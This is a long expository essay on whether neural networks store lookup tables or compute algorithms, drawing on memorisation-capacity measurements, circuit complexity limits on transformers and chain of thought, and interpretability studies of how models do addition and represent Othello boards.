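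Many programs mix calculation with lookup. Harwood gives the example f(x) = (x mod 10)², where x mod 10 is the remainder after dividing x by ten. A program could calculate the remainder and then look up its square in a small table. He counts this as computing the function, because the program has a fixed length and is right for every x, and its table has no row for any particular x. Book B also mixes the two, with a hundred stored sums. The bound therefore rules out only pure lookup tables. Another reader fairly objected that nearly all real programs are mixtures, and that which algorithm a program uses usually matters more than whether it is a table. Harwood agrees that there are many more distinctions between algorithms than this one.

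The same reader argued that calculating a function is just a very good way to compress its table. Harwood replies that even in a compressed table you can point to the part that holds a particular input and its output, but no part of Book B belongs to any particular list. He accepts that the difference hardly matters if two programs agree on every conceivable input. However, a table with fewer rows than there are possible inputs must get some of them wrong, while a program that calculates can get them all right. Two AI systems could therefore perform equally well in training but behave differently later because only one was a table.

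### How much a network can store

A language model can't store more information than fits in its file, so a model with 16-bit weights can hold at most 16 bits per weight. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this space training can fill. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. These sequences have no pattern to learn, and since 2,048 = 2¹¹, each one contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information.

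A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, because likely tokens can have short codes. The researchers calculated how many bits the trained model would save in encoding its training sequences. As they added more sequences, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The limit averaged 3.51 bits for models with 16-bit weights and 3.83 for models with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision raised it by less than 10%. These models had between 100,000 and 20 million weights, far fewer than commercial ones. The figures are lower limits on what the models can store, since training doesn't necessarily find the most efficient way to store the data.

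Other measurements are lower. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that models stored about 2 bits per weight when trained on each fact a thousand times. From this they predicted that a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than their estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks together. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also reports about 2 bits per weight, for small sets of extra weights attached to an existing model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight for transformers that had to memorise random labels.

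Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether the number of facts a transformer can store is proportional to its number of weights. They invented up to 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the smallest transformer that could learn them all. The necessary width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model) grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. But the models also needed an embedding table, which stores one such list for every token, and each new subject added a row. At the largest size, this table held 99% of the weights. If we count all the weights, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight at the six largest sizes, and the figure seemed to be levelling off. This is compatible with storage growing roughly in proportion to the total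 number of weights.

### Prompts, training examples and features

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A model with a trillion weights, at 3.6 bits each, can store 3.6 × 10¹² bits. Even if a table needed only one bit per prompt, the model would have room for about one prompt in 10⁸¹. The table would be far too large to fit whether the right figure is 0.8 bits per weight or 16.

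Most of these prompts are gibberish, and a table may need to cover only the sensible ones. Twenty tokens are roughly fifteen English words. At Shieber's estimate of five bits per word, there are 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², sensible prompts of this length, which is still about ten billion times too many for the model to store. For 100 tokens, the same estimate gives about 10¹¹³ sensible prompts.

Nobody can check the replies to all of these prompts. Even to exceed Harwood's bound directly, the model would have to give about 49 billion different correct answers. We can instead use Levesque's point about the shorter Book A. A table of whole prompts would contain almost none of the new prompts that testers might write, so it would fail on nearly all of them. A model of known size that regularly answers such prompts well is therefore not Block's machine. The prompts have to be new because the table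 might contain existing ones.

Size is a much weaker constraint on a table of *training examples*. Such a system would store passages from its training text, find the one most similar to the prompt, and adapt that passage's continuation. Each passage could serve for an enormous number of prompts, so the figure of 10⁹⁴ doesn't apply. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and a training text of 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, this model could store 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of the training text's size. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so the model can't contain a complete copy, but it could still contain a large selection of passages.

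The researchers also trained models on web text with duplicates removed and tested whether they could complete passages from it exactly. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages the models had never seen. The models must have completed the remaining passages using general patterns in language. This is good evidence that the models don't store a table of ordinary training passages, but it doesn't apply to text that appears in many copies, such as famous speeches or software licences.

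The entries in a table could also stand for features of the input, such as a digit, a word or a topic. Book B's hundred sums, for example, are enough for 10²⁰⁰ lists once there is a procedure for combining them, so size gives no reason to think that networks lack tables of this kind. The embedding table is one, with a row for each token. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find any others.

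### Random labels and simple functions

A network can have enough room to memorise its training examples even if it can't memorise all possible inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on randomly labelled images, and the networks still learned to reproduce the labels. Success on the training examples is therefore no evidence that a network has found a rule.

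Lack of space may be part of the reason networks trained on real data often find a general rule. When Morris and colleagues gave a model more and more data, its performance on unseen text got worse as the data approached the model's capacity and improved once the data exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can't store every example separately has to share information between examples, and so picks up general patterns. But lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the parity network with 1,000 neurons had plenty of room for the labels of its 1,000 training strings and still eventually learned the rule.

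A preference for simple functions could explain such cases. There are 2¹²⁸ functions from seven input bits to one output bit, and fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than its table. If training picked at random from the functions that fit the examples, it would almost always pick one that has no description much shorter than its table and does no better than chance on new inputs. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues argue that networks have a bias towards simple functions strong enough to offset the much greater number of complex ones. This bias does not prevent networks from fitting random labels when the training data require it.

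Training also affects whether a network uses patterns. Basareh and colleagues repeated their experiment with facts that followed rules. In one version, all the relations were symmetric, so if A was a sibling of B, then B was a sibling of A. When there were 360 or more facts, these fit in smaller transformers than random facts did, so the networks had saved space by using the rule. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned only two of the training settings.

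### Compression and understanding

Some critics of Searle think that compactness is evidence of a mind. In Aaronson's summary of their view, a giant table might well understand nothing, but a small and efficient program that passed the Turing test would need abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason, because we couldn't otherwise explain its small size. Aaronson finds this view interesting but doesn't commit to it. He notes the strange consequence that two programs might behave identically, yet one be conscious and the other not, because they differ in size.

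A system that is much smaller than the table of its behaviour must exploit some regularity in that behaviour. The regularity may be minor. To calculate (x mod 10)² for every whole number x, a program needs to exploit only the fact that the last digit determines the answer. A program that compresses English text exploits regularities such as common words and letter combinations, but few people would say it understands the text.

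Levesque remarks that a person who has memorised Book B knows how to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't realise that the symbols stand for numbers. If understanding is this kind of ability, a compressed circuit that gives the right answers over a huge range of inputs is good evidence of understanding within that range. If understanding also requires awareness of what one is doing, the circuit's size is not evidence for or against it.

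Even if compression is evidence of an ability, it doesn't show how far that ability extends. The transformers that learned to sort were all far smaller than a table of every list of 16 numbers, but some failed on longer lists. A network's depth also limits what it can compute in a single forward pass.

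## What a large circuit of limited depth can compute

Almost every interesting program has loops, but circuits don't. When the length of the input is fixed, we can still turn a loop into a circuit by writing out each pass as a separate piece of circuit, which programmers call unrolling.

### Unrolling a program

Consider a program that starts with a number r and repeats one instruction t times: square the number and keep the remainder after dividing by m. With r = 3 and m = 101, the first three results are 9, 81 and 97. To unroll the program into a circuit, we build a block of gates that turns the bits of a number x into the bits of x² mod m, and connect t copies end to end.

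Other parts of a program also have equivalents in gates. For an "if" statement, the circuit computes the results of both branches, a and b, and uses the condition c to select one: (c AND a) OR ((NOT c) AND b). For a loop whose number of repetitions depends on the input, the circuit contains enough copies of the loop body for the longest case, and the spare copies pass the finished answer along unchanged.

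The general method applies to any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In T steps the machine can reach only about T cells, so a circuit that recomputes every cell at every step needs on the order of T² gates. Pippenger and Fischer reduced this to the order of T log T in 1979 by rearranging the computation so that the cell in use at each step depends only on the step number. The circuit then needs gates only for that cell, and the rearrangement multiplies the number of steps by about log T. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so the circuit needs a modest multiple of 20 million gates. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this bound to relate programs to circuits.

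A very short algorithm can thus become a very large circuit. If the numbers in the squaring program have 1,000 bits, one squaring by long multiplication takes several million gates, and finding the remainder takes about as many. A thousand repetitions take roughly ten billion gates, although the program is still one line long. So we can't tell from size alone whether a network with billions of weights is carrying out a fairly simple algorithm or contains an enormous collection of facts and special rules.

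Each layer of a transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so a block learned once in a layer can be used at every position. But different layers usually have separate weights, so if an algorithm needs the same block in ten layers, training has to produce it ten times.

### Most functions have no small circuit

Unrolling gives a reasonably small circuit for anything a program can do reasonably quickly. Most functions have no such circuit. Claude Shannon proved this in 1949 by counting:

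1. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions from n bits to one bit.
2. Suppose a circuit has s gates with two inputs each. Each gate computes one of 16 functions of two bits, and each of its inputs comes from one of the n input bits or one of the s gates. There are at most 16(n + s)² ways to choose a gate, and so at most (16(n + s)²)ˢ circuits.
3. If s gates are enough for every function, there must be at least as many circuits as functions. Taking logarithms gives s(4 + 2 log₂(n + s)) ≥ 2ⁿ, so s must be at least about 2ⁿ/(2n).
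4. This counts each circuit many times, since renumbering the gates doesn't change what it computes. Correcting for the repeats raises the bound to about 2ⁿ/n.

Nearly all functions need about this many gates. For n = 100 that is about 10²⁸, whereas parity needs 99. The lookup table for 100 bits has 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, so for a typical function even the smallest circuit is only about a hundred times smaller than the table. Such a function has no pattern that would allow a much smaller circuit, and only highly structured functions have small ones.

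Shannon's argument doesn't identify which functions are hard. Nobody has proved that any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, needs more than a small constant multiple of n gates. We therefore can't use circuit size to argue that a network is too small for some impressive task, since there might be a small circuit for it that nobody has thought of.

### Circuits that no simple program generates

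Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. The family is uniform if a single simple program can print the circuit for any n. In a non-uniform family, the circuits for different lengths can be unrelated.

This freedom lets a circuit family solve problems that no program can solve. For example, if we number all computer programs, the circuit for length n can always output 1 if program n eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. Each circuit is trivial, but together they determine which programs halt. Nobody could build the family without already knowing the answers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) mentions this kind of case as a reason to prefer uniform families when studying what neural networks can do.

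The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow used to consider non-uniformity mostly a technicality. For example, a non-uniform circuit can have useful random bits built in, but a program could probably generate good enough substitutes. *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (October 2025) explains why AI changed his mind. Training takes a long time to find the weights, which the finished network then uses for every input. Fortnow treats these weights as the non-uniform part of the circuit and concludes that non-uniform circuits are far more powerful than anyone expected. He would still be very surprised if shallow circuits could solve every problem in P, the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input length.

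Strictly speaking, AI models are not evidence about non-uniformity, because a language model uses the same weights for inputs of many lengths, and a training program generated those weights. We could also write any finite number of circuits into one program. Fortnow's argument is more convincing as a claim that a circuit of moderate size can do a great deal if somebody uses enough computation to choose it. One reader of his post suggested instead that when a good shallow circuit exists, some algorithm can find it or something close to it. On this view, the surprise is that training can find good circuits. But for AI to succeed, good circuits also had to exist.

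### A fixed number of layers

The squaring circuit is deep as well as large, because each block needs the output of the one before it. If m is the product of two large secret primes, nobody knows how to avoid this sequence of steps with a practical number of gates. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so we need to know what circuits of fixed depth can compute.

Complexity theorists study this with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if a family of circuits solves it under three conditions:

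- The depth is the same for every input length.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
- The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority, and may have any number of inputs.

With some constant inputs, majority gates can test whether at least k bits are ones, which is enough to compute parity. Let Tₖ be 1 if the string has at least k ones, and 0 otherwise. One layer of gates computes T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. A second layer tests whether T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − … is at least 1. If the string contains j ones, the first j terms are nonzero, and the sum is 1 if j is odd and 0 if j is even. For 11000, the string that GPT-5.2 got wrong, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. This circuit's depth is small and constant, whereas the tree of XOR gates gets deeper as the string gets longer. Without majority gates, the class is called AC⁰, and it does not contain parity.

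Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2022 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in uniform TC⁰ if its numbers have on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the text. That is about enough to store a position in the text. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how such proofs work. Researchers build a small circuit for each part of a layer and then join the layers together. The hardest part of an attention layer is averaging n numbers, which a circuit with majority gates can do in constant depth. If the number of layers is also constant, so is the total depth.

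*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends this limit to transformers with far more precision than anyone could use in practice. Li and colleagues showed that if the number of bits of precision stays constant as the input grows, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰, so it can't compute parity on strings of every length.

TC⁰ is still a powerful class, which includes multiplying and dividing very long numbers. Keeping track of shuffles is a simple task that probably lies outside it. Suppose you have five different balls in a row and a list of n shuffles, each of which rearranges the five positions. The task is to decide whether the balls end up in their original order. You can do this by remembering the current order, one of only 120, and updating it after each shuffle. A circuit of n small blocks can do the same, so the number of gates is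 no obstacle. The circuit can also combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces the depth to the order of log n.

Nobody knows how to track shuffles of five balls in constant depth, although constant-depth circuits exist for four or fewer. For parity, a circuit can ignore the order of the bits and count the ones, but no similar shortcut is known for five balls. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five balls is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, which contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. If TC⁰ contained the shuffling task, it would contain all of NC¹, which most complexity theorists doubt. Assuming that TC⁰ does not contain all of NC¹, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) shows that transformers of fixed depth are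 also limited in following links. If the input describes two separate chains of equal length and names one item, such a transformer can't always find the last item in that item's chain without a chain of thought.

These limits depend on unproved conjectures, and Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC⁰ might even equal P. The limits also apply only to sufficiently long inputs, because a shallow circuit can contain the whole lookup table for any single input length. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer might easily solve the same problems when the input length n is small, so to apply the theory to real models we need to know how small n must be.

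### How much difference extra layers make

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognize any regular language on strings of length n, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Regular languages cover tasks like parity and shuffling, in which you can read the input once from left to right while remembering only one of a fixed number of states. By this formula, 32 layers can handle up to 64 symbols and 80 layers up to 262,144. (The paper's introduction leaves out the rounding and gives 107 and about 440,000.) The theoretical limit on shuffling may therefore matter little for a model with 80 layers.

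They prove a similar result for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. The method doubles the path length at each stage, using the fact that there is a path of at most 2k steps from A to B if some point C is within k steps of A and B is within k steps of C. This takes 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers, so 80 layers could in principle handle about two billion points. But the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million tokens for 128 points and an impractical 10²⁸ or so for two billion.

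The researchers tested the theory by training transformers to track five objects through sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. They used only 60 of the 120 possible shuffles, which in theory doesn't make the task easier. In one series, they kept the width constant and varied the number of layers from 6 to 24. The best models needed about 4.8 more layers to handle sequences twice as long, close to the 4 in the formula. In another series, they kept six layers and varied the width from 128 to 1,024. Doubling the width let the models handle only about seven more shuffles. So for this task, a deep network has a large advantage over a wide one, both in theory and after training.

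Adding blank tokens does not remove the limit on depth either. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers with a slightly idealised form of attention, a fixed number of layers and enough blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If the transformer also repeats a block of layers about log n times, it can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, where circuit depth may grow in proportion to log n. Repeating a block adds depth without adding weights, much as a loop lets a program run more steps without more code.

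In their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that these limits result from the same parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. A transformer processes all positions of a training text at the same time, which makes training on enormous amounts of text practical. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have similar limits. They also mention that the limits might help training by reducing the number of functions to search, but they have no evidence for this.

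### What a chain of thought adds

A language model can perform more sequential steps than it has layers by writing intermediate results and reading them back. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens, each the output of one gate. The information about each position includes the next gate's type and the locations of its two inputs. Attention retrieves those inputs, the rest of the layer computes the gate, and the model writes the result as the next token. Every later pass can use that result from its first layer, however many gates in sequence were needed to compute it.

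This construction needs different position information for each input length, so it is non-uniform. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives a construction that uses the same transformer for every length. It simulates a Turing machine by writing one token for each step, including how the machine moved along its tape. The transformer doesn't store the tape, so to find the symbol at the current position, it adds up all the moves so far, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and reads what the machine wrote then.

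How much this helps depends on the number of tokens:

- About log n tokens keep the transformer within TC⁰. So few tokens have a limited number of possible values (20 binary tokens have about a million), and a shallow circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one.
- About n tokens are enough for every regular language, including the shuffling task.
- If the number of tokens may be any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

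The last result covers nearly everything we ordinarily consider a practical computation, though Merrill and Sabharwal admit that running a large model so many times is probably impractical.

More recently, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that extra tokens keep helping. Even a small increase in the exponent, such as from n to n^1.01 tokens, lets transformers solve some problems that they couldn't solve before. Unlike the limits based on TC⁰, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. The proof starts from a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems with more time. Since transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other, transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ tokens than with t. To narrow the gap, the researchers suppose that some small increase doesn't help. By adding blank symbols to the inputs,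 they show that the next small increase wouldn't help either, and so on up to t⁹, which contradicts the first result. The theorem guarantees that problems needing the extra tokens exist, but they may not be useful to solve.

### What training finds

All these theorems are about what a network could compute with some choice of weights, which training might never find. Parity is the standard example, because it has a tiny circuit but can be very hard to learn.

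Suppose the answer is the parity of an unknown 20 of the 40 input bits. The parities of two different sets of bits agree on exactly half of all strings. A network that computes the parity of 19 of the 20 relevant bits therefore does no better than chance, and training, which improves the weights in small steps, has almost no signal that the network is close. There are about 138 billion possible sets of 20 bits. In the earlier parity experiment, only three of the 40 bits mattered, so there were only 9,880 possible sets, and training eventually succeeded.

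Each example gives a linear equation about which bits matter, and a program can usually find the relevant bits by solving these equations for a little over 40 examples. The circuit is also small, so the difficulty comes from the way networks learn. If the training examples also show the running parity after each relevant bit, the network only has to learn a series of XORs and can improve at each one separately.

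A chain of thought can thus help in two ways, by allowing more steps in sequence and by giving more information during training. Li and colleagues tried to separate these effects by training some transformers to write the intermediate results and then use them as input, and others to predict the same results without reading them back. On shuffles of five objects, only the first method worked well, and without a chain of thought accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, which is chance. As the theory predicts, the extra information was not enough. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC⁰, shallow transformers without a chain of thought did well at moderate lengths, but those with one did much better on long inputs. A circuit of constant depth can compute this task, so the difference probably comes from training or limited precision.

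Depth predicted quite well which shuffling tasks the trained transformers could learn. But networks with the same layers can still learn different algorithms, as the small sorting models did.

Taking in text and outputting probabilities for the next token therefore puts hardly any limit on what a system can compute. Such a system could be a network that ignores the text and always outputs the same probabilities, or a transformer that can solve any problem in P if it may write enough tokens. To find out where a trained network lies between these two, researchers have to examine the computation that training produced, and they have identified the algorithm in some small networks.

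## What has been found inside trained networks

To identify the algorithm in a trained network, researchers need to read its internal values and change them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the contents of a square on a game board, from those values. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network might never use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the values. In an ablation, they switch off a part of the network, or fix it at its average value, and see what the network can no longer do. In activation patching, they run the network on one input, save the values of some part, and insert them while the network processes a different input. If the output moves towards the answer to the first input, that part carries information that affects the answer.

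### Modular addition

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete explanations of a learned algorithm. The paper studies a one-layer transformer trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, so the answer is 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the training data contained 30% of them.

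Size doesn't rule out a lookup table here. The network has about 225,000 weights, which at 3.6 bits each could hold some 800,000 bits, while a list of all the answers takes only about 87,000. The researchers had to examine the weights, and they found that the network adds by rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 marks. If you turn the hand by a and then by b, it goes past the top whenever the sum exceeds 112, so its final position gives the remainder automatically. The network does this in four steps:

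1. The embedding table converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a hand on the dial. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many marks the hand moves for each unit.
2. The attention and neuron layers combine the two numbers, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
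4. The network does all this at five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results.

The network needs several frequencies because on any one dial some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. In the example, 45 is wrong by eight. At k = 14, eight units move the hand 112 marks, one short of a full turn, so 45 gets a cosine of 0.9985. But at k = 35 it gets −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

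Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening on the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and replacing their values with the formula's had no effect on accuracy. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance. Removing all the other frequencies from the output cut the loss (a measure of prediction error) by 70%.

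The network developed this method gradually during training. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it memorised the training sums, did badly on new ones and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its loss hardly changed on either the training sums or new ones. But deleting the five frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training sums, which showed that its internal computation was changing. Over the next 4,600 or so passes, the network lost its memorised answers, and its performance on new sums suddenly improved.

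The likely cause is weight decay, which steadily pushes the weights towards smaller values during training. Rotation gives the right answers with smaller weights than memorisation does, so once the network has both, weight decay favours rotation. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never generalised. For thousands of passes, the same weights held both memorised answers and a developing general algorithm, which ordinary accuracy tests did not detect.

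*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Vikrant Varma and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to measure how much each method contributes to an output. The researchers isolate the part of the output with the wave pattern that rotation would produce. Attributing the rest to memorisation requires assuming that the network has no third method, an assumption they present as a hypothesis.

### Many small rules for arithmetic

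Nanda's network only did modular addition. A language model learns arithmetic as it is trained to predict text, and its method need not be as tidy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. These models treat numbers of up to about three digits as single tokens, so they must produce the whole answer to a short calculation in one forward pass.

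The researchers ran Llama3-8B on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced some of its internal values with those from prompts such as "21 + 17 =". Only a few attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) mattered, and they copied the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer at that position. When the researchers kept only this circuit and fixed everything else at its average value, it accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure. In each later layer, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough.

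Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was strongly active whenever the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, a range that includes the example's answer, 158. It raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. Each such heuristic slightly raises the scores of many answers, and the network produces the correct answer because it has the highest total score.

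For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one heuristic. This figure depends on a lenient standard. They drew up the list of heuristics after looking at the neurons, and they counted a match if the prompts that activated a neuron most strongly overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic applied to.

Their ablations are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on prompts to which it applied by an average of 29%, from a starting point of 95%, and had less effect on other prompts. The model still got many answers right because several heuristics support each one. Switching off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other heuristic neurons. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer from the applicable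 heuristics brought accuracy close to zero. This was true from the earliest stage of training at which the model could do arithmetic reasonably well, so the heuristics had probably not replaced some earlier method.

The researchers also looked at why the model makes mistakes. On the prompts it got wrong, the matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. These prompts had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected that the model might lack heuristics for them.

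Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor run a robust algorithm. The component circuit is compressed in the sense used earlier, since it covers a huge number of sums with a few thousand neurons, but it contains no rule that is right in every case.

### Numbers on a helix

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave a very different explanation of almost the same models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

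Inside these models, the representation of a number had a part that grew steadily with the number and a part that went round in circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. On this account, the models add by turning dials, much like Nanda's network. For 36 + 59:

- On the dial with period 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 at 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, so the hand points to 5, the last digit of the answer.
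- On the dial with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, so the hand points to 95.
- The dial with period 2 shows that the answer is odd, and the one with period 5 shows that it is a multiple of five.

The dial with period 100 may not be enough on its own, because one unit on it is only 3.6 degrees, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. One unit on the dial with period 10 is 36 degrees, so an error of the same size is less likely to change the last digit.

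To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and patched in internal values for the right one. Patching in the full set of values, thousands of numbers, raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. A reconstruction from the helix alone, which has only nine coordinates, raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the best general-purpose summary of the same length. The helix therefore seems to capture most of what GPT-J uses to represent a number in addition.

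The researchers also found that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not work out exactly how the neurons turn two helices into one. They suspect the neurons use trigonometric identities, as Nanda's network does in its "Clock" method, but small networks can also add with a variant called "Pizza". The helix worked less well on some other tasks. When the models had to multiply by 1.5, for instance, it raised the correct answer's score by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the general-purpose summary. It also played a smaller part in Llama, and the researchers say rotation may be only one of several methods the models use.

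The two explanations overlap. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds to even numbers a heuristic, but it also reads the dial with period 2. The main disagreement is over whether the model forms a single representation of the sum that later layers read. The patching experiments are good evidence that GPT-J does. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features contribute to addition but regard them as only part of a more complex mechanism.

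### Two paths through one sum

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied addition in one of the company's own commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons in such a model often respond to a confusing mixture of things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the neuron layers, with up to 30 million features that tend to respond to something recognisable, and traced which features influenced which on a particular prompt. For 36 + 59, they found two paths working in parallel:

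- **Approximate size.** Some features respond to a number near 36 and others to a number near 60. Together they activate features for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** One feature responds to a number ending in 6 and another to a number ending in 9. Together they activate a feature for the entry "6 + 9 ends in 5".

The model then combines the results of these paths and answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

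The last-digit path is a small lookup table with entries for pairs of digits, like the table of a hundred sums in Levesque's Book B. Book B also needs an instruction for carrying, but in the model the approximate path determines the tens digit. Neither path could find the answer alone, because the table gives only the last digit and the estimate is off by three.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from text by people who add that way. A model's explanation of its method is also an output, and the computation that produces it can be separate from the computation that produced the answer.

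The substitute used for tracing copies the real neurons imperfectly. For Haiku, the best version had an error of about 22%, and when the researchers made the same change in the substitute and the real model, the effects differed more with each layer. They therefore treated the traced paths as hypotheses and tested them by suppressing features in the real model. The results support a mixture of the two earlier explanations. Some features resembled the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark had described with circles, but others, such as features for sums beginning with 9, did not. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

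Models can also use their addition machinery for other tasks. In *a geometric calculator*, the interpretability research company Goodfire asks Llama 3.1 8B which month is six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February, all in one forward pass. A model that relied only on stored facts about months, or on heuristics specific to them, would not compute the intermediate 14.

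Other models rely on a heuristic whose errors we can predict. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models look ahead by one digit when they add. A model that writes a sum from left to right must choose the hundreds digit before it writes the tens or the ones, so it needs to anticipate any carry. For 147 + 293, looking at the tens is enough, because 4 + 9 = 13, which produces a carry. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the ones, which the heuristic ignores.

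If the digits are random, this ambiguity arises 10% of the time with two numbers. With three numbers, the ones can carry a 2, so the result is also uncertain when the tens add up to 8 or 18, and the figure rises to 20%, then to 30% with four numbers. This fits Baeumel and colleagues' finding that the heuristic works fairly well for two numbers and fails for more.

### Models that play Othello

Researchers can use board games to study whether a network has a world model, meaning information from which it could predict the effects of actions. In Othello, which is played on an 8 × 8 board, when you place a disc you turn over any of your opponent's discs that lie in a line between it and another of your own. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, known as Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal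 next moves. They wanted to know whether the network was working out the position on the board or had only learned patterns in the lists.

According to a short history in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Li's group recovered the board from the network's internal values with non-linear probes. This left some doubt, because a non-linear probe might be powerful enough to compute the board from a record of the moves. Later researchers found that a linear probe was enough if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe only takes weighted sums, so it can't do much of the computation itself. The new labels also suit the network, which predicts moves for both players and can apply the same rule to each if it represents discs as "mine" and "theirs".

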